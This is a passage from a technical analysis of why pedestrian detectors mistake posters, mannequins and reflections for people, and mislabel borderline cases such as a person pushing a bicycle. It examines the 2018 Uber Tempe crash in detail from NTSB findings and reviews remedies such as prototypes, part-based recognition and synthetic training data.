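Detectors can classify part of an image as background instead of assigning it to one of the object classes, and training teaches them to do this for anything that appears without a label. If the training images contain many unlabelled statues, a detector can learn to treat statues as background. It has little chance to learn this for deer if deer almost never appear in the images.

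*The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) compares a detector trained on pedestrians alone with one also trained to recognize riders, such as cyclists and motorcyclists, as a separate class, since detectors can confuse them with pedestrians. When riders reported as pedestrians counted as errors, the average miss rate for pedestrians was 11.0% without the rider class and 10.3% with it. When such reports did not count, the rates were almost equal, at 9.4% and 9.3%. The extra class helped mainly by reducing confusion between the two groups. The gain was small, and a vehicle has to avoid riders anyway, but Braun and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that a separate class for pictures of people could work in the same way.

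### Posters and reflections in street images

The EuroCity Persons dataset contains more than 47,000 images taken through a car's windscreen in 31 European cities. Annotators used a separate class for reflections of people and for depictions of them, such as large posters. If a detector reports one of these as a pedestrian, it counts as a false positive. This is stricter than the relabelled Caltech test described earlier, which ignores such reports. The separate class does not include solid figures such as statues, so the dataset does not separately measure how often detectors mistake those for people.

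Braun and colleagues examined the errors of their best detector, a version of Faster R-CNN, at a setting that produced an average of 0.3 false positives per image. Clothes, depictions and reflections were among the main things it mistook for pedestrians. About three-quarters of all false positives were less than 80 pixels high, the height of a person roughly 30 metres away. But those caused by clothes, depictions and reflections also occurred at larger sizes, where the image shows more detail, and the detector gave them high confidence scores.

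Raising the confidence threshold removed other errors faster than it removed depictions and reflections. At six false positives per image, about 60% of them were badly placed boxes that touched a real person or an area the test ignored. At 0.004 per image, this share had fallen to about 40%, while the share of depictions and reflections had grown. A strict threshold removes a vague shape in the leaves because it resembles a person only slightly, but a good photograph of a person may resemble the typical pedestrian more closely than many real pedestrians do.

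Mistakes in the training labels can make the problem worse. Braun and colleagues added false pedestrian boxes to the training data in places where a partly trained detector had wrongly reported a person with high confidence. The false boxes equaled about 10% of the number of real pedestrians, and they raised the average miss rate from 9.4% to 12.7%. Adding false boxes at random places had no effect at 20% and raised the miss rate only to 9.9% at 50%. Labeling look-alikes as people is much more harmful than labeling random patches of street as people, probably because it obscures a distinction the detector already has difficulty learning.

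In 2016, *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* concluded that false positives have well-defined sources that developers could target one by one. *A Full-Stage Refined Proposal Algorithm for Suppressing False Positives* (2025) still calls false positives one of the most persistent challenges in pedestrian detection. That description covers every kind of false positive, so it does not show how well current detectors handle posters or mannequins.

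### Animals, toy cars and projected figures

Nayal and colleagues built their system to mark the parts of a street image that belong to none of its 19 known classes, but it labelled some distant animals as pedestrians. They suggest this happened because pedestrians were one of the most common classes in the training images and because animals with legs look like people from far away. The system also failed to mark some tractors and boats as unknown because they resembled cars and trucks. These are individual examples rather than a measured error rate, but they show that being able to reject objects as unknown does not help much when they look like known ones.

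The system also confidently labelled a toy car on the road as a car. Nayal and colleagues explain that a small car in an image may be either a toy nearby or a real car far away, and that depth or scale may be needed to tell which. A toy 30 centimetres long at a distance of 5 metres appears as long as a 4.5-metre car at 75 metres. On a flat road, however, the two appear at different heights in the image. From a camera 1.5 metres above the ground, the toy's wheels are about 17 degrees below the horizon and the real car's about 1 degree. A classifier that takes the object's position into account can therefore often tell the two apart from a single image, although position can be misleading on a hill.

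People can also create look-alikes on purpose. In 2020, Ben Nassi and colleagues showed that projected or displayed images could make commercial driver-assistance systems react as if the objects shown were real. A projected figure has no solid body, so a depth sensor can be used to detect the fake. The demonstrations prove that such errors are possible but not that they are common, because images designed to trigger a car's brakes are rare on ordinary streets.

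The label "bicycle" is correct for a bicycle carried on the back of a car, but a vehicle that takes every bicycle for a cyclist would expect a rider to turn or stop independently of the car. The EuroCity annotators drew separate boxes around riders and the vehicles they were riding, and marked groups of riderless bicycles with a box of their own. Labels like these can be used to train a detector to look for the rider.

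### What needless braking costs

Mistaking look-alikes for people matters because a car passes far more posters and shop windows than people who step out in front of it, and sudden braking has its own dangers. Braking for a mannequin is still much safer than driving into a person when the car must do one or the other.

Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes at 8 metres per second squared because of a poster. A second car is following one second behind, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking equally hard. The first car stops in 12 metres. The second car has 26 metres in which to stop, but covers 21 of them before its driver starts to brake, and hits the stationary car at about 38 km/h. The second driver was following too closely, as many drivers do. When a bus brakes hard, standing passengers can fall even if nothing hits it.

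Small error rates add up in a large fleet. If each of 1,000 cars passes 500 pictures and models of people a day and brakes for one in 1,000 of them, the fleet makes 500 needless stops a day.

However, reports of needless braking are a poor guide to how often look-alikes cause it. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars after 354 complaints of unexpected braking. Drivers know that the car braked but cannot see which object, if any, the software reported. Some needless braking has nothing to do with resemblance. In 2021, Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars that could brake without reason, which it blamed on a communication fault between two onboard chips. Resemblance to a person also does not explain the stops for phantom debris mentioned earlier.

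A camera-based detector on its own would produce far too many false alarms to control the brakes. The EuroCity camera recorded 20 images a second, so 0.3 false positives per image would be six a second. Even 0.004 per image would be about five a minute. Braun and colleagues explain that production cars do much better because they also use radar, LiDAR or a second camera, and check whether an object is on the ground and has a plausible height. These cars also track objects from frame to frame, which reduced false positives by up to 37% in an earlier study. Detectors are less accurate on distant objects than on near ones, but errors on distant objects matter less for driving.

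Trying to avoid needless braking can also make a system miss more people. According to Braun and colleagues, a driver-assistance system may detect only about 90% of pedestrians and still be acceptable if its false-alarm rate is "essentially zero", because the driver is there to handle the rest. Raising the confidence threshold to reach that rate makes the detector miss the real people with the lowest scores first. If it scores people by how closely they resemble typical pedestrians, the wheelchair user will be among the lowest scorers, while a convincing mannequin may still be classified as a person.

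## The person pushing a bicycle and the 2018 Tempe crash

A borderline object fits two classes, or its class depends on the labelling rule. Someone pushing a bicycle is upright and moves at walking pace, like a pedestrian, but has a frame, handlebars and two wheels alongside, like a cyclist. People who clearly see a wheelchair user or a mannequin agree about what they are seeing, but two annotators who see a person pushing a bicycle equally clearly can label that person differently unless they have a rule to follow.

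Classifiers based on resemblance are unstable on objects that resemble two classes almost equally. Suppose a person pushing a bicycle is 2.0 units from the pedestrian prototype and 2.1 from the cyclist prototype. If the person turns slightly and the distances become 2.1 and 2.0, the label changes from "pedestrian" to "cyclist", although the image has barely changed.

In March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software changed her label repeatedly and never settled on "pedestrian". The software used these labels to predict where she would go.

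### How datasets label people with bicycles

*Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025) reproduces the official guidelines for the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of labelled driving data. Annotators label a person riding a bicycle as a cyclist, but if a pedestrian is pushing a bicycle, they label the person and leave the bicycle out. They do the same for shopping carts and for carried objects larger than 2 metres. If they can't tell from the camera image whether something is a pedestrian, they don't label it. *CorrMem* (2026) quotes another part of the guidelines, under which annotators do not label mannequins, statues, posters or reflections.

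Braun and colleagues do not state a rule for pushed bicycles in the EuroCity Persons dataset, but they report that their best detector missed some pedestrians leaning on bicycles. Their list of riders' vehicles includes bicycles, motorbikes, scooters and wheelchairs, so the dataset classes wheelchair users as riders, along with motorcyclists.

In nuScenes, a box labelled "bicycle" includes the rider but not anyone standing next to the bicycle. *MOTChallenge* (2020), a benchmark for following people through video, counts anyone walking, standing, cycling or skating as a person to track. It neither rewards nor penalises a system for finding people who are sitting or lying down. EuroCity's standard scoring also ignores them, so neither score measures how well a detector finds people in those poses.

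*CAR* (2021) adds detailed descriptions to Cityscapes, a set of street images, and records a person's activity separately from the person's class. Annotators can mark a pedestrian as riding or as pushing something, and a bicycle as having a rider or not. They can therefore label someone pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian who is pushing something, next to a bicycle without a rider.

KITTI, an older driving dataset, and the Tsinghua-Daimler Cyclist dataset also include both pedestrians and riders, but in very different proportions. The table uses counts from Braun and colleagues. The EuroCity counts cover only daytime images, and the KITTI counts are estimates.

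| Dataset | Pedestrians | Riders | Pedestrians as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroCity Persons | 183,182 | 18,216 | 91% |
| KITTI | 9,400 | 3,300 | 74% |
| Tsinghua-Daimler Cyclist | 8,919 | 23,442 | 28% |

These proportions can decide the label of a borderline object. If a person pushing a bicycle is on average as similar to the pedestrians as to the riders, the exemplar rule gives "pedestrian" a probability equal to the share in the last column. A classifier that stored the EuroCity examples would probably label that person a pedestrian, while one that stored the Tsinghua-Daimler examples would probably label the same person a rider. With enough labelled examples of people pushing bicycles, a classifier would instead follow whichever label the annotators had chosen for them.

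### One detection under several rules

Suppose a detector draws a box around a person's body and labels the person a pedestrian. The table shows how the benchmarks would score that detection if the person were riding a bicycle or pushing one.

| Rules | Person riding | Person pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Wrong, the person is a cyclist | Right |
| MOTChallenge | Right | Right |
| EuroCity, strict scoring | Wrong, the person is a rider | Depends on the annotator |
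| EuroCity, lenient scoring | Not counted | Right or not counted |

Because of this difference in scoring, the EuroCity detector trained only on pedestrians, described earlier, had two miss rates for the same detections. Strict scoring would also make it an error to label the woman in DREDF's anecdote a pedestrian, because the dataset counts her as a rider.

Rules about what a box should include can change the result even when the annotator and detector agree on the class. Seen from the side, a person might fit a box 0.6 metres wide and 1.7 metres high, while the person and bicycle together need a box of the same height but 1.8 metres wide. If the annotator leaves the bicycle out and the detector includes it, the two boxes overlap by 33%, which is too low for the detection to count.

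A different labeling rule can change what a car does if the car predicts movement from labels, whereas in a benchmark it changes only the score. The label "bicycle" had some basis in Herzberg's case, since there was a bicycle in the road, but nobody was riding it.

### What the Tempe car detected

The main account of the crash is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, it was travelling north at about 45 mph in the right-hand lane, with an operator in the driver's seat. Herzberg, 49, was crossing where there was no crosswalk, coming from the median on the car's left and pushing the bicycle at her left side.

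The system used radar, LiDAR and cameras to detect objects, and could classify each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. The table lists the classes and predicted paths that the NTSB obtained from the car's data. The first classification came from radar, and all the later ones came from LiDAR.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
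| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer to the right of an object it had classified as stationary. Herzberg was walking in that direction, and 0.3 seconds later the plan no longer worked. The car was slowing slightly by then, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction, and it hit her at 39 mph.

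### How the labels produced wrong paths

The system located Herzberg throughout most of the approach. Its errors lay in her class and her future path, and the second error followed from the first. To predict a path, the software combined an object's previous positions with a goal that depended on its class. Three features of this method worked against her:

1. When an object's class changed, the software discarded its previous positions. One position gives no speed or direction, so a newly reclassified object could appear to be standing still.
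2. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally received the goal of travelling along that lane. "Other" objects received no goal, and the software treated them as static. It ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.
3. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk received no explicit goal either. The software could still predict that they would cross, using their observed speed, but only if it went on classifying them as pedestrians.

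The entries at 2.6 and 2.5 seconds show the first two features in turn. At 2.6 seconds, the class changed to "bicycle", so the software lost the object's history and predicted that it would stay where it was. At 2.5 seconds, the software had some history again, but it had also assigned the object the goal of a bicycle in traffic, so it predicted movement along the left lane. Neither predicted path crossed the car's lane.

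A program that ignored the labels could have predicted the collision from Herzberg's earlier positions by assuming that she would keep walking in the same direction at the same speed. Based on the lane widths in the NTSB report, the centre of the car's lane was about 40 feet from the median kerb. Herzberg was about 10 feet from the kerb 5.6 seconds before the impact, so she covered roughly 30 feet in that time, at an average of 5.4 feet (1.6 metres) per second. If she walked steadily, she was about 26 feet from the kerb at 2.6 seconds, in the left lane and moving towards the car's. These figures are rough, because the car may not have been in the centre of its lane and she may not have walked at a constant speed.

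The correct label alone might not have been enough. If the software had switched to "pedestrian" 2.6 seconds before impact, it would still have discarded her earlier positions and assigned her no goal of crossing the road. It would also have needed to keep that label long enough to measure her speed again.

### Whether she was misclassified by resemblance

A resemblance-based classifier might produce these repeated changes of class for a borderline object, but they do not show that Uber used one. Any classifier can switch labels when two classes have nearly equal scores, whether or not it compares objects with prototypes. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, explains that the system combined data from its three kinds of sensor, gave some tracking methods priority over others, and took account of how recent each observation was. The report does not describe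 the classifier's features, training data or decision rule.

She may also have been hard to see. At 5.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 100 metres away, and the LiDAR's stated range was just over 100 metres. It was dark, she wore a dark coat, and the bicycle had no reflectors facing the car. In the forward camera's recording, she becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. However, investigators who visited at the same time of night found the road considerably brighter than it looked on video.

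Poor visibility is unlikely to be the whole explanation. At the NTSB's request, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. Uber reported that this newer version correctly classified the pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before impact, and predicted that she would cross. If so, the sensors had recorded enough information to identify her, and the older software had failed to use it. But the result comes from Uber's own simulation, and the developers knew about the crash when they prepared the new version.

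Uber could have tested whether the bicycle caused the misclassification by running the original software on someone making the same crossing with and without a bicycle. Without that comparison, the crash is weak evidence that resemblance to cyclists misled the classifier. It is much stronger evidence that a planner can fail when its predictions depend on class labels, because the car's data include the wrong path predicted after each label.

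### The one-second suppression of braking

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the system had recognised that a collision was imminent. It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had designed it to do this in any emergency, which it defined as a situation where avoiding a collision required either of the following:

- deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), or about 0.71 g
- a change in deceleration faster than 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³), a limit that makes the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach full allowed force

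During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, while the operator had a chance to take over. The system did not alert her when the suppression began. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. The delay also slowed the system's response to a real person.

If a collision was still avoidable after the delay, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually rather than braking hard to lessen the impact. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

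The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from her when the suppression began. The table estimates how fast the car would have been going when it reached her if it had started braking at that moment instead. The estimates assume that deceleration starts at zero and that the brakes respond instantly to commands.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed on reaching her |
|---|---|
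| None until the suppression ended, as happened | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², built up at 5 m/s³ | About 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², built up at 20 m/s³ | About 23 mph |

Removing the suppression would therefore have made little difference on its own, because the braking force would still have built up too slowly. A faster build-up would have slowed the car much more, but the car would still have hit her if she had remained in its path. To avoid the collision, the system needed to predict her path earlier.

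### Whether the car had room to stop

The software first labelled Herzberg a bicycle 2.6 seconds before impact. Suppose it had instead predicted at that moment that she would walk into the car's lane. The car was travelling at 44.6 mph, or 19.9 metres per second. The stopping distance within the system's own limits has two parts:

1. Deceleration builds up at 5 m/s³ and reaches 7 m/s² after 1.4 seconds. In that time, the car covers 25.6 metres and slows to 15.0 metres per second.
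2. The car then brakes steadily at 7 m/s² and needs another 15.0² / (2 × 7) = 16.1 metres to stop.

The total is about 42 metres, or 2.1 seconds of travel at the car's original speed. The NTSB places the car about 74 metres (243 feet) from the impact point 3.9 seconds before impact. The car travelled about 26 metres in the next 1.3 seconds, so it was about 48 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact. Working backwards from its later speeds puts that distance at about 50 metres.

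The car could therefore have stopped 6 to 8 metres short of her without exceeding its normal limits. This simplified calculation leaves out delays in the software and brakes, and the margin would have covered only 0.3 to 0.4 seconds of delay.

The design of the emergency response made that margin especially important. While the car could still stop within its braking limits, the situation did not count as an emergency and the one-second suppression did not apply. If the system had instead predicted the collision 2.1 seconds before impact, and only a complete stop would have avoided it, stopping would have required more braking than the limits allowed. The system would then have waited a second, still been unable to stop in time, and begun only a gradual slowdown. Predicting her path half a second later could therefore have led to a collision with hardly any braking instead of a full stop.

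Slowing the car without stopping it might have been enough to avoid the crash, because Herzberg would have had more time to leave its path. Volvo simulated how the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had disabled during automated driving, would have responded to 20 variations in her walking speed and angle. Braking started 1.4 seconds before the original impact. In 17 cases, the car slowed enough for her to get past, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

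These results assume ideal sensors and come from the manufacturer. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, physically repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

### The probable cause and the contributing factors

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her personal phone had visually distracted her throughout the trip. It named three contributing failures at Uber's Advanced Technologies Group:

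- inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- ineffective oversight of vehicle operators
- a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to pay too little attention to an automated system that rarely fails

It attributed all three to the group's inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing. A blood test had found methamphetamine at a level that strongly indicated impairment.

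The operator's phone was streaming a television show during the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. Her last glance down began about six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin a response that would have prevented the crash.

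Uber had weakened human oversight of its test cars. About five months before the crash, it reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Uber had trained its operators to expect pedestrians to cross away from crosswalks, and its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Yet the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.

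The NTSB addressed the misclassification in a separate finding, not in its statement of probable cause. The finding faulted Uber for inadequately managing the risk from the kinds of limitations its system was known to have, including the failure to classify Herzberg and predict her path. The investigators expected an experimental classifier to make mistakes, and they criticized Uber for having too few other safeguards to prevent a mistake from killing someone.

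### Changes after the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day. When it resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, it had made these changes:

| At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|
| A change of class erased an object's history | The software keeps earlier positions after a change of class |
| Pedestrians away from crosswalks had no explicit goal | Crossing the road there is a possible goal |
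| The system suppressed braking for one second in an emergency | No suppression |
| No hard braking if a collision was unavoidable | Hard braking to reduce the impact |
| Deceleration built up at no more than 5 m/s³ | Up to 20 m/s³ |
| Volvo's emergency braking was off | It stays on during automated driving |
| One operator, with infrequent video checks | Two operators, with an alert if the driver looks away for several seconds |
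| Tests at up to 45 mph | Tests at up to 25 mph |

Uber also created a separate safety department and began setting up a formal system for managing risk, which it expected to finish in four to five years.

With the first change, a classifier can switch between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" without making a moving person appear to stand still. This would help with any object whose label keeps changing, including objects that nobody thought to add to the training data.

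Removing the suppression could have brought back the false alarms it was meant to prevent, but Uber reported no increase in hard braking for hazards that did not exist. That result covers only tests at up to 25 mph, where a car needs much less distance to stop and can wait longer before braking hard. It therefore does not show how often the system would have braked needlessly at the speed of the Tempe crash.

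## Whether more examples and richer features remove the errors

Uber's changes after the Tempe crash made a wrong label less dangerous. Developers can also try to get the label right by giving the classifier more examples, or features that better separate members from non-members. Most of these remedies address only one of the two errors, and some make the other worse.

### Several prototypes per class

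Extra prototypes help a classifier recognize unusual members of a category. In the two-feature example, adding a second pedestrian prototype at (4, 2) corrected the wheelchair user's label, but the classifier still labeled the mannequin a pedestrian.

Feifel (2025) tested the idea on a detector in *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral dissertation from Oldenburg. His network had four pedestrian prototypes and no labels for different kinds of pedestrian. Training brought each pedestrian's features and the nearest prototype closer together and moved the prototypes away from the background. A penalty kept the pedestrians from all matching the same prototype.

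With prototypes, the detector's average miss rate for clearly visible pedestrians near the car was 0.16%, compared with 1.16% for an ordinary detector, but for those farther away it was 3.66%, compared with 3.07%. Only "ghost detections", boxes drawn where there is no pedestrian, counted as false positives in these rates. The improvement may have little to do with prototypes, because the ordinary detector's miss rate for nearby pedestrians ranged from 0.08% to 1.47% when its early layers were changed. Feifel also looked at the five pedestrians closest to each prototype and found it hard to say what distinguished the four groups, as the network had not sorted people into recognisable kinds, such as standing and seated.

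Annotators can define the kinds instead. The detectors in the Montreal tests detected wheelchair users well once they had been trained on a separate wheelchair category. *MicroVision* (2026), a dataset of more than 8,000 images of pavements and cycle paths, uses separate labels for active riders and stationary vehicles. A detector trained on such labels can learn that a parked bicycle is not a cyclist, which helps with one look-alike error. But someone first has to think of each subclass and collect examples of it.

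### Prototypes near the class boundary

A class average lies in the middle of its class, although the difficult decisions concern objects near the edge. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, uses the training examples closest to the boundary between two classes and places the boundary as far from them as possible. In the two-feature example, these are the wheelchair users at (4, 2) and the street objects at (4, 0). The line halfway between them is

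limb score = 1

This gives the same rule as before, which accepts the wheelchair user and the crawling person but also accepts the mannequin. Moving the prototypes from the class averages to the edge would therefore correct both rejections without new data.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to ProtoPNet in *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification*. ProtoPNet's usual training pushes the prototypes of different classes apart. For each pair of classes, the new method finds the two prototypes that are least alike, one from each class, and makes them more similar. This draws the prototypes towards the boundary between the classes. A second set, called trivial prototypes, stays far from the boundary, and the network adds the scores from the two sets.

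The table gives the accuracy on cropped bird photographs for networks with the same early layers.

| Prototypes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original ProtoPNet | 77.6% |
| Two sets far from the boundary | 81.8% |
| Two sets near the boundary | 82.4% |
| One set of each | 83.2% |

Two sets far from the boundary already scored 81.8%, so most of the improvement over ProtoPNet came from other changes. Across six choices of early layers, combining the two types beat the better same-type pair by only 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points.

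Wang and colleagues tested only birds, cars and dogs, and did not score unusual members separately. They used the same number of prototypes for every class, but acknowledge that classes with unequal numbers of examples may need different numbers of prototypes. The method can learn boundary prototypes that separate people from mannequins only if the training data include labelled mannequins and the features record some difference between the two.

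### Rebalanced, synthetic and selected data

Rebalancing makes rare examples count for more, either by showing them to the network more often or by penalising errors on them more heavily. How much this helps depends on the classification rule. In the two-feature example, the exemplar rule with a sensitivity of 1 gave the wheelchair user a 0.18 probability of being a pedestrian. Counting each of the three stored wheelchair users five times raises this to 0.53. The prototype rule would have to count each of them about 85 times to move the pedestrian average close enough for the wheelchair user to be classified as a pedestrian.

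Neither change adds information about people crawling. Yang, Tu and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of rebalancing in *FOMO-3D*. They argue that its success is limited because it still relies on the few rare examples in the original data, and that it often lowers accuracy on common classes.

Synthetic images can supply examples that cameras rarely record. Huang and Ramanan reduced the miss rate on the Precarious Pedestrians photographs by combining synthetic images with real ones, but a network trained only on rendered scenes may do badly on real streets. Feifel measured this gap, and the table gives the average miss rates on real street images for clearly visible pedestrians near the car.

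| Detector | Training images | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with body-part labels | 2,975 real | 0.24% |
| Ordinary, with body-part labels | 9,885 synthetic | 11.74% |
| Based on body-part concepts | 9,885 synthetic | 9.98% |
| Based on body-part concepts | 9,885 synthetic, plus real images without labels | 3.09% |

Training on three times as many images gave a miss rate almost 50 times as high, so the number of examples matters less than how closely they match real street scenes. Unlabelled real images closed much of the gap, and street video is much cheaper to collect than to label.

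Developers can also choose which real images to label. *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (2025) combines a vision-language model (a network trained on both images and text) with outlier detection to find scenes with rare objects, such as bicycles in unusual positions. It argues that a larger dataset may not help with rare objects unless the scenes are also more varied. An outlier search can find a crawling person only if the cameras have recorded one.

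### Looking up stored examples

A system can also keep a library of labelled examples and compare each new object with them while it is running. This is the exemplar rule applied to a network's features. If a fleet's vehicles fail to recognise someone on a hand-powered cycle, the developer can add the image to the library the same day without retraining the network. Feldman and Zhang's results make this approach plausible, because a single training image often determined whether a network recognised a similar test image.

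This evidence is indirect, because their networks learned from those images during training and did not look them up. A lookup also works only if the network places the new cyclist near the stored one, and it may not do so if the two are seen from different angles. Speed is a smaller problem. Comparing an object directly with a million stored examples of 500 features each takes about half a billion multiplications, and programs that search only the most promising part of the library need far fewer.

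Storing images of mannequins labelled "not a person" helps the classifier recognize look-alikes whose images show a seam or a stand, but it helps little when a mannequin is distant and its features match those of many stored adults.

### Recognising parts

A person who looks unusual as a whole may still have an ordinary head and arms. Part-based recognition uses such parts to reject fewer unusual members of a class. It can also accept fewer look-alikes by treating some parts as evidence against the class.

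Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019) built a network of this kind in *Classification-by-Components*, which follows the psychologist Irving Biederman's theory that people recognise objects by their components. For each class, the network learns whether a part should be present, should be absent or does not matter. If d is the probability that the image contains a part, r⁺ the weight on its presence and r⁻ the weight on its absence, then

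score of a class = Σ [r⁺ × d + r⁻ × (1 − d)] / Σ (r⁺ + r⁻)

The sums run over all the parts. A part that does not matter has zero for both weights and drops out.

Suppose the pedestrian class has four parts. The head and torso should be present, and a metal stand should be absent. The legs are either required or optional. If each part that matters has a weight of 1, the scores are as follows.

| Object | Legs required | Legs optional |
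|---|---|---|
| Person in full view | 1 | 1 |
| Person whose legs are hidden by a car | 0.75 | 1 |
| Complete mannequin, stand visible | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Complete mannequin, stand not visible | 1 | 1 |
| Poster of a head and torso | 0.75 | 1 |
| Wheelchair user whose frame looks like a stand | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Making the legs optional stops the classifier from penalizing the person behind the car, but it also gives the poster a perfect score. The rule against metal stands lowers the wheelchair user's score as much as the mannequin's. When no stand is visible, the complete mannequin has every part the classifier looks for, so it scores as high as a person.

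A part-based network can rely more on the absence of parts than on their presence. Saralajew and colleagues trained a version of their network with 5,000 parts on ImageNet. On average, each class gave a strong positive weight to about five parts and a strong negative weight to about 2,782. If a pedestrian detector worked this way, someone carrying a ladder or wearing a bear costume could lose points for every part that belonged to another class. On ImageNet, the correct class was among the network's five highest-scoring answers for 82.4% of images, close to the 82.8% for AlexNet, a network from 2012. Saralajew and colleagues' network processed about 370 images a second, as fast as an ordinary network with the same early layers.

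The network does not always learn parts. On handwritten digits, a version with ten components usually learned one whole-digit prototype for each class. With only nine components, the network recognised the digit 1 mainly because it did not look like an 8.

Feifel's second design uses parts of the body that annotators have labelled. It works in four steps:

1. The early layers turn the image into a grid, with a set of features at each position.
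2. The network measures the squared distance from each position's features to four learned points, which stand for head, torso, arm and leg.
3. A position counts as a body part if its distance is below a limit learned for that part.
4. Other layers propose boxes around pedestrians, and a rule discards any box that contains no body part.

This rule requires only one visible part, so it does not discard a person just because their legs are hidden. A complete mannequin passes even more easily because it has all four parts, so the rule cannot exclude a good look-alike.

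On synthetic test images, the detector with learned points missed an average of 2.44% of clearly visible pedestrians near the car, compared with 2.71% for a similar detector without them. With different early layers, the detector with learned points did worse, at 3.38% compared with 3.24%. The gain was more convincing when Feifel trained both detectors on synthetic images and tested them on real ones. The overlap between predicted and labelled body parts was then 60.1% with the learned points and 47.9% without them. None of these results covers mannequins or people whose legs are hidden.

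The network does not check whether the parts fit together. Feifel suggests adding a stage that assembles them into whole people. This stage could reject a head-shaped bush above two leg-shaped posts if their spacing was wrong, but a strict spacing rule would also reject people who are crawling or folded into a low cycle seat. It would not reject a mannequin, because the maker copied the arrangement of its parts from a person.

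### Context, motion, depth and heat

The surroundings can help identify an object when its appearance is ambiguous. Suppose an image is 20 times as likely to come from a person as from a person-like object. At a busy crossing, where people outnumber person-like objects by 10 to 1, the odds that the image shows a person are 200 to 1, a probability of about 99.5%. On a fast road, where person-like objects outnumber people by 100 to 1, the odds for the same image are 20 to 100, a probability of about 17%.

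This calculation is correct on average, but it is wrong for the driver who has broken down and is walking across the fast road. Context features reflect where pedestrians usually are, so a pedestrian in an unusual place is an atypical example even if they look ordinary. Uber's software made a similar assumption about behaviour when it did not assign a goal of crossing to pedestrians outside crosswalks.

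Networks can also pick up context that nobody meant them to use. Some of Wang and colleagues' trivial prototypes for two species of albatross matched the sea behind the birds. A photograph of an albatross on land would lack that evidence.

Other measurements depend less on place. The table lists what each can contribute, judging from what it measures.

| Cue | Look-alikes it can expose | People it may fail on |
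|---|---|---|
| Context | Figures on roofs and billboards | Someone crossing where few people do |
| Motion | Statues and mannequins | Someone standing still, or a wheelchair user if the system expects moving legs |
| Depth | Posters and projected figures | Someone lying flat, or too distant for many laser points |
| Heat | Unheated mannequins, statues and posters | Someone in thick clothing, or anyone on a road as warm as their skin |

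Heat comes closest to the feature that Medin and Schaffer's mannequin lacked, because living people produce it. Their multiplication rule would reject a cold mannequin on this one mismatch, but it would also reject a real person whose coat hid most of their heat. It would be safer to treat warmth as evidence for a person without treating its absence as proof that nobody is there. The classifier could then still recognize the person in the coat, but it would also mistake some mannequins for people.

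### Large pretrained models

An open-vocabulary detector looks for whatever a user names, instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. It learns from large collections of images and text, which may include many strollers and wheelchairs even if the driving data contain few. *3D Open-Vocabulary Detection via Visual Alignment and Generative Captions* (2026) applies this method to Waymo's driving data without training on any human-drawn 3D boxes.

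Yang and colleagues built FOMO-3D around OWLv2, an open-vocabulary detector trained on more than 10 billion pairs of images and text. OWLv2 draws boxes on the camera images, and a second pretrained network estimates how far away each pixel is. The system uses these distances and the LiDAR data to place the boxes in 3D, adds the boxes proposed by a LiDAR detector, and refines the combined list.

On nuScenes, its average precision for the rarest classes was 27.6%, compared with 20.0% for the best earlier system in the comparison, a version of Ma and colleagues' system. Ma and colleagues report higher scores for their system, given earlier, which make the advantage look much less certain.

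| nuScenes class | Ma and colleagues' system, as Yang and colleagues report it | FOMO-3D | Ma and colleagues' own figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.7% | 90.7% | 89.2% |
| Child | 8.8% | 29.8% | 32.1% |
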